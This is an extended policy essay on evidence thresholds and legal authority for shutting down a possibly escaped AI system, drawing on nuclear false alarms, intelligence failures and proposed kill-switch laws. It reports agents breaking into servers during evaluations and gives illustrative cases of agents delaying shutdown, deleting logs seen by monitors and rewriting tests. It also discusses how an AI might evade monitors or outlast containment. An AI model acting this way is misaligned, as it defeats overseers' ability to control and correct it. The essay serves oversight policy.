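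The Soviet alarm came at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. RFE/RL reports that Petrov had orders to pass any warning up the chain of command. He judged this one false, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits that decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation. The evidence for this incident is weaker than the American documents because it remained secret until the early 1990s and much of the story depends on what Petrov said later.

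Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack was sensible, but it would have failed in November 1979, when the false alarm showed an attack as large as a real one was expected to be. The same reasoning would help even less with an alarm about a rogue AI, because nobody knows what the first day of a real case would look like.

Opinions differ on how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, since starting a bomber's engines on false data is premature but still a long way from a launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same errors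 could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

The record is too short to show how often alarms lead to irreversible mistakes. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and four threat assessment conferences. None led to an irreversible mistake. Even if all 147 had been equally difficult, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate of such mistakes would be about 2%. For the four threat assessment conferences alone, which were the hardest cases, it would be about 50%.

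### Two sensors that work differently

The American system used two kinds of sensor that worked on different physical principles, a design Hart and Goldwater call dual phenomenology. Satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false detection by a satellite but not by a radar. In 1960 a radar in Greenland registered echoes from the moon as an attack, an error a heat sensor would be unlikely to share. When both kinds of sensor detect the same missiles, a single ordinary cause can rarely explain both readings, so the combined likelihood ratio is close to the product of the two.

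The rule protects against errors in the sensors but not in the equipment that handles their data. In both American cases, the fault was in computers that combined the data or sent out the results. Officers noticed because some sensor data reached them directly rather than through NORAD. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

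Sensors can correctly detect a missile launch without showing whether it is an attack. In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four real missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. Even if every satellite and radar had detected the missiles, officers would still have had to work out where they were going.

None of the evidence from July 2026 fully met the two-sensor rule. The records that Hugging Face and OpenAI compared had different owners, which made them hard to falsify together, but both were software logs. Access records, transcripts and the output of AI monitors are software logs too, and an intruder with enough access might alter any of them.

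An electricity meter at a data centre, combined with traffic measurements from separate equipment on a network operator's cable, would come closer. Neither depends on the suspect computer's software, and together they could confirm that a machine that should be idle is working hard and sending data. But someone mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account would produce the same readings. AI evidence can therefore meet the rule for claiming that something is running, but not yet for claiming that nobody controls it. To support the second claim, investigators would probably have to seize a machine, examine its storage with their own equipment and find out whether anyone had been giving it orders. This could take days.

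### High confidence in a fabricated source

Intelligence agencies often have no sensor that could settle a question within minutes. In October 2002, American agencies jointly stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The United States invaded five months later, and inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

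The commission traced nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities to one man, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, whom it judged to be a fabricator. German intelligence handled him and gave the Americans little access to him, but American defence intelligence still circulated almost a hundred reports of what he had said. The number of reports could have made the evidence seem extensive to readers, even though they all came from the same witness.

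A second source had seemed to support part of the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but the October estimate still included his information. In an AI emergency, with briefings changing every hour, a retracted report could similarly remain in use unless somebody checks every document that repeats it.

Another of the commission's findings applies to any search for a rogue AI. Analysts thought activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased, but satellites had also been photographing those sites more often. Investigators who have just heard an alarm will search harder too. If one ordinary computer in 1,000 has something odd in its logs, searching 1,000 computers will turn up about one oddity, and searching 100,000 will turn up about 100. An adviser who reports that the signs are multiplying should also report how many more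 computers investigators have searched.

### What a mistaken shutdown would do

If the official orders a national shutdown on evidence like this, the harm begins at once, whether or not the AI system exists. Two past interruptions give some idea of the scale. In August 2003 a power failure affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for up to four days. A joint task force of the two governments reported estimates that it cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion. The public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later attributed about 90 additional deaths in New York City to the failure. In 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access for five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million.

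Both figures are probably lower than the cost of a long shutdown of a rich country. The Egyptian estimate covers lost telecommunications and internet services but not the effects on other businesses, and economies depend much more on the internet now than in 2011. In 2003, engineers were trying to restore power from the start, whereas an escalatory measure stays in force until someone shows that the threat has gone. The harm is also likely to rise faster once backup fuel and stocks of medicine run out. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, though he does not measure how quickly.

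Other governments may also mistake containment for an attack. An electromagnetic pulse is the extreme case, but some ways of shutting down the internet carry a similar risk. Vermeer considers disabling the 13 root servers, which support the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Three of the twelve organisations that operate them are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Another option, stopping traffic through the largest network companies, would require control of many firms outside the United States. If Washington seized control of these foreign organisations without permission, their governments would reasonably see it as an attack on their infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects that containing a system entrenched in several countries will require either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty.

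The 1979 false alarm caused a diplomatic quarrel even though the United States had launched only fighters and a command aircraft. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with one of their own. A US defence official would not rule it out. A country that suddenly disconnects itself could alarm its rivals in the same way, because a government planning an attack might also disconnect first to protect its networks.

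Disconnection could hurt the defenders more than the AI system. Vermeer expects that about a day after the root servers went down, most attempts to look up a website's address would fail. A capable AI might avoid these lookups by using stored numerical addresses. Investigators might be unable to reach their own monitoring tools while the system they were looking for stayed connected. Even if the alarm was false, an ordinary criminal or a foreign intelligence agency could take advantage of the confusion.

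### Staged alarms and disbelieved ones

Some people would want to cause a false alarm. A hostile government that could not bring down another country's network might try to trick that country into doing it. People had designed the test data of November 1979 to look like an attack, and any organisation that rehearses AI emergencies will have similar material that a thief could reuse. A forger could also put copies of a freely available model on hijacked servers, label them with a developer's name and have them send threatening messages. The first investigators would find a real AI system on computers whose owners had not installed it. Electricity meters and network records would be consistent with that finding, because the computers really would be running.

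No amount of this evidence can distinguish a real escape from a perfect imitation. If the two were equally common, the probability of a real escape could never exceed 50%. If imitations were a tenth as common as real escapes, the limit would be about 91%. To reach 95%, the official would have to believe that real escapes were at least 19 times as common as perfect imitations, or find evidence that a forger could not produce.

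Investigators might get evidence that the system is acting on its own by blocking one of its routes without announcing it. A simple fake would stop. A forger could steer the copies around the block by hand, but the instructions would have to travel over a network, where investigators might find them. Investigators could also identify the model and check whether it can do what people fear. A threat to seize the power grid is less credible from a small model that anyone can download.

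False alarms also affect whether people believe the next alarm. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them.

It is reasonable to trust a monitor less after false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an alarm in the earlier example had a 9% chance of being real. If experience showed that the rate was 1%, that chance would fall to about 1%. This would still justify isolating one facility, so even an alarm from an unreliable monitor deserves some response.

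A false alarm should reduce trust only in the monitor that failed, and only until the fault is fixed. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD changed the format of its routine test messages. It also moved software testing off the live system to a separate facility that cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Warnings after those repairs deserved more belief than earlier ones, but not complete belief. Brown warned Carter in June 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

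An adversary could exploit this loss of trust by staging several easily exposed false alarms before a real attack. An AI system trying to avoid containment would have the same incentive. Hart and Goldwater noticed that the command posts seemed confused even after everyone knew the June 1980 data were wrong. They asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with such stray data, but did not answer the question.

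### When certainty comes too late

People can also explain away a true alarm. On December 7, 1941, an American destroyer reported shortly before 7 a.m. that it had attacked a submarine near the entrance to Pearl Harbor. A few minutes later, an army radar station detected a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took the radar operators' call told them not to worry, because he knew that American bombers were due from California. His explanation was reasonable, since the bombers really were on their way. Japanese aircraft attacked less than an hour later. The two warnings came from different instruments operated by different services, but nobody combined them in time.

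A warning about an escaped AI system is most useful during Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window, before the system has built up redundant copies. It then still depends on a few computers, the stolen passwords or keys it uses to access them, and the network links through which it could copy itself. The computers are probably in a data centre, because large models need specialised chips. Once any copy can replace the others, disconnecting a few achieves little, and a loss of control that was extremely hard to reverse may become impossible to reverse.

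Nobody has measured how fast this would happen outside an experiment. Suppose the system starts with one copy, the number of copies doubles at a steady rate, and authorities can isolate at most 100 machines at once.

| Time for copies to double | Copies after four days | Time until there are 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 65,536 | 1.7 days |
| 12 hours | 256 | 3.3 days |
| 1 day | 16 | 6.6 days |
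| 2 days | 4 | 13.3 days |

In July 2026, it took four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack to identify its source. Depending on how quickly the system's copies doubled, an investigation of that length could end with four copies to isolate or with more than 65,000. Real growth would slow as the system ran out of suitable computers, but the official could not assume this would happen soon enough.

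Demanding certainty can therefore guarantee that containment fails. Suppose the dangerous system is real, and each day the evidence for it gets stronger while the chance of containing it falls. As before, cutting the national network does 200 units of harm, and the system would do 1,000 if it were not contained.

| Day | Probability that the threat is real | Chance that containment works | Harm prevented on average | Net benefit of cutting the network |
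|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 160 | −40 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 250 | 50 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.1 | 95 | −105 |

Of the three days, only day 2 justifies cutting the network. On day 1 the evidence is too weak. On day 4 it is excellent, but the cut would do more harm than it prevents. An official who insists on 95% certainty will never act while it would still help, however well the investigators work.

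If the chance of success were still 0.5 on day 4, the cut would have a net benefit of 275 units, so waiting would have been right. The official also cannot know on day 2 that the evidence will keep improving. If the 50% estimate is accurate, about half of the cuts ordered on such evidence will be very expensive mistakes that the official will have to defend. A government that will not accept this should expect to act too late against fast-moving threats, unless smaller measures can slow them down.

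SAC, for example, took a smaller measure when its bomber crews started their engines at the first sign of attack, without waiting for confirmation, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because it did not commit anyone to a nuclear strike and the crews could switch the engines off again. Isolating a few suspect machines, or sending engineers to the sites where they could disconnect a network, would similarly preserve the official's options during the investigation.

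### Where the missile comparison fails

The officers of 1979 knew roughly how long they had. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union, and one from a submarine may take less. They could spend six minutes on a check and still know roughly how much time was left. With an escaped AI system, a six-minute delay might be negligible, or it might matter a great deal if the system was already copying itself.

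A missile warning is also shown to be false if nothing has landed after half an hour. With an AI system, a week without further signs could mean that it never existed, or that it has left dormant copies and is waiting for people to lose interest.

Missile warning staff also knew what they were looking for. The satellites compared each heat source with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, and the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months. People investigating an AI system have no recordings of a real rogue AI and little chance to practise on one. Unlike a missile, an adaptive AI system might also notice the investigation and change the records investigators are reading, or stay quiet until they stop.

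The nuclear cases may make restraint look safer than it would be with AI. Retaliation would not have stopped missiles already on their way, so officers who waited for radar did not give up a chance to save their cities. Containment might stop an AI system, so delay could do more harm. A mistaken nuclear launch would also have done far more harm than a mistaken disconnection of one region. For both reasons, the official should be willing to disconnect a region on weaker evidence than a president would need to launch missiles.

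## Who may order a shutdown, and on what finding

Under American law, nobody has authority over a running AI system comparable to the well-defined authority to order a missile launch. An official could therefore lose hours finding out who can sign a shutdown order. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the phrase "kill switch" makes this look like an engineering problem. Perez thinks the law must settle what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

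The US government has already forced two AI models out of service without such a law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on July 1.

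The department had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method would let users get the model to find software weaknesses and write code to exploit them, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do the same, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government published neither a specific finding nor a legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it had or how much it thought it needed.

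### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the U.S. government explicit power to order shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. Lieu's office published a draft dated July 13, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the same main triggers and powers in the introduced bill.

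The bill covers companies that offer a very large model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model is large enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million.

The U.S. Congress draft would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules on what companies must be technically able to do, such as stopping a model or cutting off its users. While writing them, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework that applies when there is "evidence of a credible risk". Its measures range from slowing the model down to shutting it off, and include moving dependent services to a backup. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary could reject the framework after considering it, and nothing in this part of the bill authorises the government to order a measure because a risk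 is credible.

The power to give orders, later in the bill, has a different test. The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill sets no standard of proof for this determination. One Secretary might act at 51% confidence and another wait for 95%, and both could claim to have followed the law. A court reviewing the order would probably ask whether the Secretary's reasoning was arbitrary, as American courts usually do when a statute sets no other test for an agency's decision. That test would rule out an order with no evidence behind it, but the Secretary still wouldn't know in advance how sure to be.

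### From a hidden log entry to mass deaths

The definition of a covered incident is very broad. Only one of its four branches requires any harm.

| Covered incident | Harm required | A mild case that might qualify (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down | None | An agent delays its shutdown to save a file |
| Concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | None | An agent deletes a failed command from a log that a monitor reads |
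| Pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | None | A coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes |
| Unintended conduct that kills people or does economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | None, because the minimum harm is already large |

Under the bill, the third of these is a "loss-of-control scenario" even if the developer can end it in seconds. The definition does not require the incident to be serious, although a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the emergency power as one for use "when a serious incident occurs". The proportionality requirement is the main protection against a full shutdown over something as minor as a deleted log entry.

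A broad definition also makes the official finding less informative. Suppose one covered incident in 1,000 comes from a system that nobody can stop. The Secretary could then be certain that an incident had occurred, while the probability of a rogue AI was only 0.1%. That is too low to justify even isolating one facility, which had a threshold of 0.125% in the earlier examples.

The words "has occurred" cause the opposite problem, because they make the Secretary wait for an incident. If advisers see a 60% chance that a model will copy itself to outside servers tonight, the Secretary can't yet order a shutdown, even though the hours before the copying are the best time to act. The broad definition partly makes up for this, because a system preparing to escape has probably already hidden something or tampered with a restriction. The Secretary could base the order on that smaller act if someone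 has noticed it.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without some exclusion, a company that deliberately provoked a model into resisting shutdown in a laboratory would have to report the result. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test at the time, so the exclusion might cover that attack too.

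OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, since the agents were working on assigned challenges throughout. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. That answer works for red-teaming, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which might not have to be controlled.

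A court might reasonably conclude that breaking into another company's servers is outside any test, whatever the agents were doing beforehand. The sponsors probably want that result, since Anadolu Agency links the bill to a recent rogue AI incident. But a Secretary with a few hours to act shouldn't have to predict how a court will read the exclusion. The same doubt would apply to the break-ins by Anthropic's models and the AI Security Institute's incident, which also began in evaluations. The RubyGems flood came from a training run, so the exclusion might not cover it. Limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test would remove most uncertainty.

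Even if the attack counted as a covered incident, the government might learn of it late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so it could have waited until August 4 to report.

### Review after the order

A company that objects to an emergency order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failing to decide counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

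A company could therefore spend a week under a mistaken order before the Secretary, the same person who gave it, had to answer. This may be tolerable for one company's model. In the Hugging Face case, investigators needed four days after the public disclosure to find the source, so important new evidence could arrive within a week.

The same procedure would work badly for a national disconnection. Egypt's internet shutdown of 2011 lasted five days, so a disconnection of that length could end before the first review was complete. Under the bill, only the company that received the order may petition, though it must warn users where practicable. A hospital that depended on the model could not petition, and in a national disconnection nearly everyone harmed would be in the same position.

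Perez describes how little a victory in court can achieve. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

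### Who could cut a network

H.R. 9917 would not authorise drastic containment. Its orders would go to the company that runs the model, which would carry them out itself. Anadolu Agency notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The bill would therefore help with a developer's own agent, or with a criminal who uses a developer's service. It would help much less with a copy running on hijacked computers, because the developer could obey the order fully while the copy kept running.

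An older law might allow a wider shutdown. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet this covers. The section also makes attribution legally important. An attack directed by a foreign government could support a proclamation of a threat of war, but it is much less clear that an attack by an AI system acting for no government could.

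Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. To fill this gap, he proposes an emergency power over the infrastructure on which AI systems run.

He also studied about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two AI models from different companies classified each case independently, and he kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Cases involving harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while those involving physical harms or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

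The finding that most systems went unstopped is more reliable than the explanation for it. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible and what was missing. After allowing for chance, agreement on the second question was fairly weak (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The cases also end in May 2026, before the July attacks, and include only those that were reported. If the pattern for agents is right, a new legal power will achieve little unless somebody also builds the means to use it.

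### How the other rules compare

California has gone further than any other state in proposing a shutdown power, but it has not enacted one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's September order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch. In 2024 he vetoed a bill with such a requirement.

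Recommendations in California would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

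This test improves on H.R. 9917 because it covers a danger that has not yet caused an incident and refers to the strength of the evidence. But "compelling" is not a standard legal term, and it comes from a news summary, so the formal test may differ. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. That limit is sensible if the company can still contain the system, but officials could lose valuable time if they first had to establish a refusal. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

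Three members of Congress released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Bureau of AI reports that the bill would allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The European Union's AI Act requires the organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it when there is "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may resume.

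| Rule | Who decides | Required finding | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident "has occurred" | Bill, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline |
| California's recommendations | State officials | "Compelling evidence" of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Would need legislation; lawmakers return on December 7 |
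| EU AI Act | Organisation using a high-risk system | "Reason to consider" that it presents a risk | Enacted, with duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| OpenAI's internal rule | OpenAI's responders | Nobody has shown a serious alert to be false within 30 minutes | Company policy |

Aviation law shows that a legislature can authorise a quick stop without requiring proof of the cause. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before investigators had determined the cause. China had grounded it two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier, which shows that regulators with clear powers can still disagree about when the evidence is good enough.

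A grounded aircraft is safe, but a chemical plant can be more dangerous during an abrupt shutdown than while running, so American law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators. A power grid is more like the plant, so an official with the authority to shut one down will still need engineers to decide how to do it.

### Thirty minutes to disprove an alert

After the July attack, OpenAI adopted a rule to pause unless responders can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule doesn't require anyone to show that an agent has escaped, or even that it probably has.

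British railways used a similar default in the nineteenth century. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book under which a driver who ran over a warning detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. Stopping a train unnecessarily did much less harm than running into another one.

The same reasoning supports pausing an evaluation. With the earlier figures for June 27, a pause was worthwhile if the alert had more than a 2% chance of being real, so a 9% chance would easily justify one. Cutting the national network at the same probability would prevent 45 units of harm on average but cause 200.

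A missed deadline is also weaker evidence of a real threat in a national emergency. Suppose responders can disprove half of all false alerts within 30 minutes and never wrongly dismiss a real one. An alert is then twice as likely to remain unresolved if the threat is real, so missing the deadline raises the probability of a real threat from 9% to about 17%. When the possible culprits include foreign governments and unknown copies on private computers, investigators could disprove almost no false alerts in half an hour. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the probability would stay near 9% and a national shutdown triggered by the deadline would mostly be a response to slow investigations.

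The burden of disproof also falls on different people in the two cases. OpenAI's responders have the company's logs and can look for an innocent explanation, so the rule gives them a reason to look quickly. The people harmed by a national shutdown have no records that could prove no rogue AI exists. Anyone who wanted to cause a shutdown would only need to raise a false alarm that takes more than 30 minutes to disprove.

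A rule can also fail because people don't follow it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study that found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on June 27 and chose not to. The company should therefore record how often responders pause on time, including after alerts that turn out to be false.

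### Which standards of proof transfer

Courts also have to decide how sure to be before they do harm. Their standards are set in words, and judges mostly avoid translating them into percentages.

**Reasonable suspicion** lets American police stop a person briefly. It requires specific facts, but much less than an even chance that the person has committed a crime. The standard suits short, reversible measures such as pausing a run or isolating a facility. Requiring specific facts helps even when the action threshold is very low. A frightening rumour might seem to meet a threshold of 0.125%, but an official who had to point to a particular log entry or connection could not isolate a facility on the rumour alone.

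**The balance of probabilities**, the usual standard in civil cases, means more likely than not. It makes sense when a wrong decision for either side would do about the same harm. With the earlier figures, it would forbid cutting the national network at a probability of 45%, although the threshold for acting was 40%. It would allow an infrastructure shutdown at 55%, although the threshold was 67% even with a 90% chance of success. It is better suited to deciding afterwards whether a company should receive compensation.

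**Clear and convincing evidence** is a higher standard, which lawyers often put at around 75%. The US Supreme Court required it in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. The court thought a bare majority of the evidence was too little for such a serious loss of liberty. It declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet that standard. Investigators of a possibly rogue AI face similar uncertainty, so this may be the most natural legal standard for an order that harms many people.

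It would still lead to some wrong decisions. In the earlier example where the evidence improved while containment became less likely to work, a 75% standard would have blocked the network cut on day 2, the only day it was worthwhile, and permitted it on day 4. Every standard of proof has this weakness because it sets how certain the threat must be without considering whether containment would work.

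Courts do weigh harms when they decide whether to issue a temporary order before trial. In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula. If P is the probability that the party asking for the order is in the right, a court should grant it when:

**P × harm from wrongly refusing > (1 − P) × harm from wrongly granting**

Posner's formula is close to the action threshold, but it counts the harm of the order only when the order is mistaken. For the national network, wrongly refusing the order would fail to prevent 500 units of harm and wrongly granting it would cause 200, so Posner's threshold would be about 29% instead of 40%. A court can reasonably care less about harm to a defendant who was in the wrong, but the people cut off from a network have done nothing wrong even if the threat is real, so the official has to count their losses either way.

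The US Supreme Court has since been stricter about such orders. Perez notes that in 2008 it called a "possibility" of irreparable harm too lenient a test and required the harm to be likely. So if a government had to ask a judge for permission, the judge might refuse despite good evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophe.

The law of self-defence sets no fixed probability for necessity. In many legal systems, a person may use proportionate force against an imminent attack if they reasonably believe it is necessary, even if they turn out to be mistaken. Two parts of this standard also suit shutdown orders. An official should have to show that a milder measure would not have been enough, and others should judge the decision by what the official could have known at the time. Officials who could be blamed in hindsight might wait for certainty.

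Self-defence does not justify the harm a shutdown causes, because it permits force against an attacker and a shutdown mostly harms bystanders. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court's main reason was that the law violated the dignity of the innocent passengers, but it also observed that officials would often be unsure what was happening on board. Few shutdowns would kill people so directly, though a long power cut would certainly kill some.

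The requirement that an attack be imminent also needs changing. An escaped AI system may be easiest to contain long before it does serious harm, so an official who waited until the harm was imminent could miss the only chance to prevent it. A better test for containment would be whether waiting for more evidence would probably lose the last good opportunity to act.

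## Matching the evidence to the measure, and deciding when to lift it

Sometimes the last good chance to act passes before anyone can make a decision. For example, thousands of AI agents bidding against one another for electricity could do serious damage before an engineer had read the alert, so someone would have to choose a trigger in advance and let a machine apply it. If a system instead works around each obstacle, people have to judge every step, including when it is safe to reconnect the system.

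### Circuit breakers and escalatory measures

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trigger automatically and reset quickly, for accidental loss of control, where the trouble ends once the systems can no longer affect one another. He recommends escalatory measures against an adversary. Officials order these one step at a time, with higher approval for each harsher step, and keep each in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. He takes the idea from nuclear strategists, who used such steps partly to signal resolve, but his main aim is to keep the response in proportion.

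One of his models for the circuit breaker is the stock market. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The New York Stock Exchange reports in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) that trading stopped and restarted as planned each time. A working group found that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, although the group consisted largely of the exchanges that run the system. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, so the halts gave traders time to think but did not remove their reasons to sell.

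A market can reopen after a fixed 15-minute halt because a mistaken halt does little harm and nothing is waiting to exploit the reopening. A fixed time limit is less suitable for containing an adaptive AI system, which might wait it out.

Nuclear reactors, another of his models, show how to make an automatic trigger more reliable. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering (CE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a design in which four identical channels monitor the reactor and shut it down only if two agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another common design, which has two pairs of sensors and shuts the reactor down only if at least one sensor in each pair detects a problem. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 checks and misses 1 in 100 real dangers, independently of the others.

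| Arrangement | False shutdowns per million checks | Misses per million real dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Any two of four | 6 | 4 |
| At least one in each of two pairs | 4 | 200 |

Both arrangements improve on a single sensor in both respects, but only because the sensors fail independently. Four AI monitors reading the same log would not come close to these rates.

A reactor also combines an automatic shutdown with a restart that people have to order. This would suit an AI data centre, because nobody may know at first whether a fault or an adversary is responsible, and Gruetzemacher admits that he does not explain how to tell the two apart during detection. An automatic trigger could isolate the facility immediately, and staff could keep it isolated until they had inspected it. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting machines in a "safe mode" so that staff can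 run diagnostics before normal work resumes.

### Keeping automatic triggers away from power stations

Gruetzemacher generally rejects circuit breakers for Class 2 measures because a false positive would do so much damage. If 5% of a monitor's alerts were real and each alert automatically shut down a country's infrastructure, there would be about 19 mistaken shutdowns for every justified one. With the earlier figures, even a shutdown with a 90% chance of success was worthwhile only if there was at most one false alarm for every two real threats.

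He makes an exception for cases in which the loss of control has damaged people's ability to carry out containment. If nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, a procedure that defaults to a shutdown without further orders may be needed. He would set the thresholds for triggering it extremely high.

The exception makes sense if nobody could act otherwise. But lost contact is weak evidence of a rogue AI, since a storm, a software fault or a human attack could also cause it. Cutting the national network could cause it too, so a deliberate Class 1 measure might set off an automatic Class 2 one. A safer design would require physical signs of an attack as well as lost contact, and would give local operators a radio link independent of the public network.

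Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that tampering with one causes a disconnection. That is sensible for one data centre, but for a national network it would let an attacker disconnect the country by tampering with the breaker.

### One incident, worked through

In this hypothetical incident, the threat is an AI system that nobody can stop and that would do 1,000 units of harm. Before any alarm, advisers put the probability of this threat at 1 in 1,000.

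At 2 a.m. a developer's monitor flags an agent that seems to be copying model weights out of a data centre. The monitor catches half of real cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, so the alert has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability that the agent is copying weights to about 5%. This is above the 0.125% threshold for isolating one facility, so staff should isolate the data centre at once, without waking the official.

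By morning, a network operator has checked its own equipment and found that large amounts of data left the facility overnight for machines that do not belong to the developer. Some of those machines are now sending similar data elsewhere. The advisers think this pattern is 20 times more probable if the threat is real than if it is not, even when the monitor has already raised an alarm. The probability that the threat is real rises to 50%.

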